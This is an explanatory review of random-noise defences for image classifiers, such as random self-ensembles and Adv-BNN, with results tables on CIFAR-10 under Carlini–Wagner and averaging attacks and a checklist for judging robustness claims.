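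In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) accept that noisy training is a form of Lipschitz regularisation, but they doubt that regularisation explains the whole effect, because these defences also add noise at prediction time.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the defence with the Carlini–Wagner attack, assuming that the attacker knew about the noise. The attack looks for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The setting $c$ sets the weight on causing an error relative to keeping the change small. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG16. Without a defence, this network classifies about 92% of unaltered images correctly.

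| Defence | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.03$ | $c=0.06$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| Noisy training images and bounded activations | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

The paper's headline comparison, at $c=0.03$, is 86.06% against 8.93%. The advantage is large at every setting, although the defended network also fails on most images at $c=0.2$.

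The same $c$ can change an image by different amounts, depending on the defence. In tests by Dziedzic and Krishnan, one setting of $c$ produced an average change of 0.63 against a random self-ensemble and 0.57 against another defence. Comparing networks at equal amounts of change is fairer. When Liu and colleagues allowed an average change of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against an undefended network and about 20% against a random self-ensemble.

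Averaging over 50 draws gave about 8 percentage points more accuracy than a single draw when $c$ was below 0.4. Above $c=1$, where the average change exceeded 0.93, the ensemble did worse than a single draw. Liu and colleagues suggest that most noisy networks are then wrong, so combining them removes the occasional correct answer. Voting can amplify errors in the same way. Without an attack, accuracy stopped improving at about 10 draws.

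They also trained a network with noise and switched the noise off for prediction. It did worse under weaker attacks, which they take as proof that the ensemble is crucial. But switching off the noise removes both the averaging and any difficulty randomness causes for the attack. The comparison between 50 draws and one is better evidence that averaging helps, because both predictors are noisy.

### Why the bound doesn't cover an attack

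The Jensen bound also holds at an altered image $x+\delta$, but there it involves $J(x+\delta,y)$, the average loss over noise around the altered image. Training lowers the average loss around the original images. An adversary looks for a $\delta$ that makes $J(x+\delta,y)$ large.

Random noise is a poor substitute for this search because it rarely points in the worst direction. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies a distance of 1 from a flat decision boundary, and the network is confidently right on one side and confidently wrong on the other. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of about 11, but its component towards the boundary is typically about 0.2. The noise moves the image across the boundary in about 3 of every 10 million draws, so $J$ can be almost zero even though an adversary can move the image across with a change only slightly longer than 1.

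The method has a guarantee that Liu and colleagues didn't claim. Because the input noise is Gaussian, the certificate for averaged predictors applies, whatever noise the inner layers add. If the winning label has a mean probability of 0.9, no change to the input shorter than 0.26 can alter the full average's answer. This guarantee depends on the smoothing theorem and the size of the input noise, and noise in the inner layers alone would not provide it.

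Minimising $J$ doesn't even favour keeping the noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) makes the amount of noise on the weights trainable. With ordinary training, the noise shrank to almost nothing, and the network correctly classified 92.11% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% of attacked ones. The noise remained substantial in the early layers only when the network also trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

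### Later tests of the same defence

Many later tests limit how much each pixel can change instead of limiting the total distance. A limit of 0.035 per pixel allows a total distance of up to 1.9 for a CIFAR-10 image, about nine times the average of 0.21 in the earlier comparison. Lower accuracies under these attacks therefore don't contradict the original results.

At that limit, *Adv-BNN* reports 45.4% accuracy for its own method and about 14 percentage points less for both the random self-ensemble and adversarial training. It concludes that adding noise "blindly" to every layer is not the best use of randomness. *Parametric Noise Injection* lists the self-ensemble at 40% under a per-pixel attack, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training, though the two networks have different architectures.

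Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 using an attack that averages over the noise. Averaging over ten draws lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about 10% compared with the standard attack, and further draws had less and less effect. They infer that the standard attack had been missing useful information because of the randomness, but averaging didn't completely defeat the defence. Adversarial training did better than the self-ensemble against per-pixel attacks but worse against Carlini–Wagner attacks. Combining the two improved on adversarial training alone.

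Other attackers see only the model's outputs. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), seven such attacks failed against the self-ensemble between 22% and 53% of the time, and most of them succeeded more than half the time.

### Results for similar defences

The follow-up method in *Adv-BNN* combines random weights with adversarial training. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, tested it on STL-10, another ten-label image collection, and found that the method's advantage disappeared when the attack averaged over the noise.

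| Largest change per pixel | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN, original attack | Adv-BNN, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 30.6% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| 0.07 | 10.8% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

Part of the change came from a better baseline, since Zimmermann had retuned the adversarial training. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found more broadly that even relatively simple attacks defeated networks with random weights, and that earlier claims that such networks are inherently robust contained conceptual and experimental errors.

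Networks without adversarial training have often done much worse. In *RAIN* (2020), attacks that average over the randomness reduced three methods that alter the input before classification to almost 0% accuracy. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues revisited five random defences that averaging attacks had already broken. Standard attacks without averaging still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, so these defences had too little randomness to stop even standard attacks. Against heavier Gaussian noise, averaging raised the success rate of a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong label, from 34.8% to 40.3% with the same amount of computation.

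Gao and colleagues also argue that training a network to tolerate the noise removes some of the noise's protection. In their example, the inputs are single numbers from two equally common Gaussian classes, centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1. The table gives the results of their formulas when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an adversary can move the input by 0.5.

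| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise without retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise with retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The robustness measure in the last column falls as the classifier adapts to the noise, while accuracy under attack rises. Noise appears to add robustness here only because it causes many errors before the attack begins, and the measure excludes those errors. The final vote gives the same predictions as the original classifier.

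Gao and colleagues found a similar loss of protection in experiments on images. Training on noisy images made networks more accurate but also made targeted attacks much more successful. The result doesn't conflict with smoothing certificates, which they exempt from their criticism.

Some random defences have held up better. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that averaging made the attack no stronger. On CIFAR-10, *Learn2Perturb* (2020) tested three methods that combine noise with adversarial training, using attacks that averaged over 80 draws. The methods kept accuracies of 48.65%, 51.19% and 53.34%. These results don't show that noisy training alone would provide the same protection.

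*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested defences against an averaging attack that sees only the model's scores. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one existing noise-based defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the logits, did considerably better.

Two guides to evaluation help explain why early results can be too favourable. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must judge the average over noise draws, using enough draws to estimate it accurately. Otherwise an attack may appear to fail or succeed because of sampling error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first checking that the attack works with the noise fixed. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty.

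### A checklist for similar claims

1. Which predictor does the proof cover, and is it the one that people will use?
2. Does the noise at prediction time have the same distribution as the noise used to compute $J$?
3. Does the final quantity in the proof depend on the true labels?
4. What is the measured value of $J$, and what error rate does it allow?
5. Does the bound use held-out data, or a theorem that covers new data?
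6. Do the approximations hold at the noise level actually used?
7. For altered inputs, is there a certificate, or only a record of attacks that failed?
8. Did the attacks account for the randomness, and did they work with the noise fixed?
9. Do comparisons between defences allow the same amount of change to the input?
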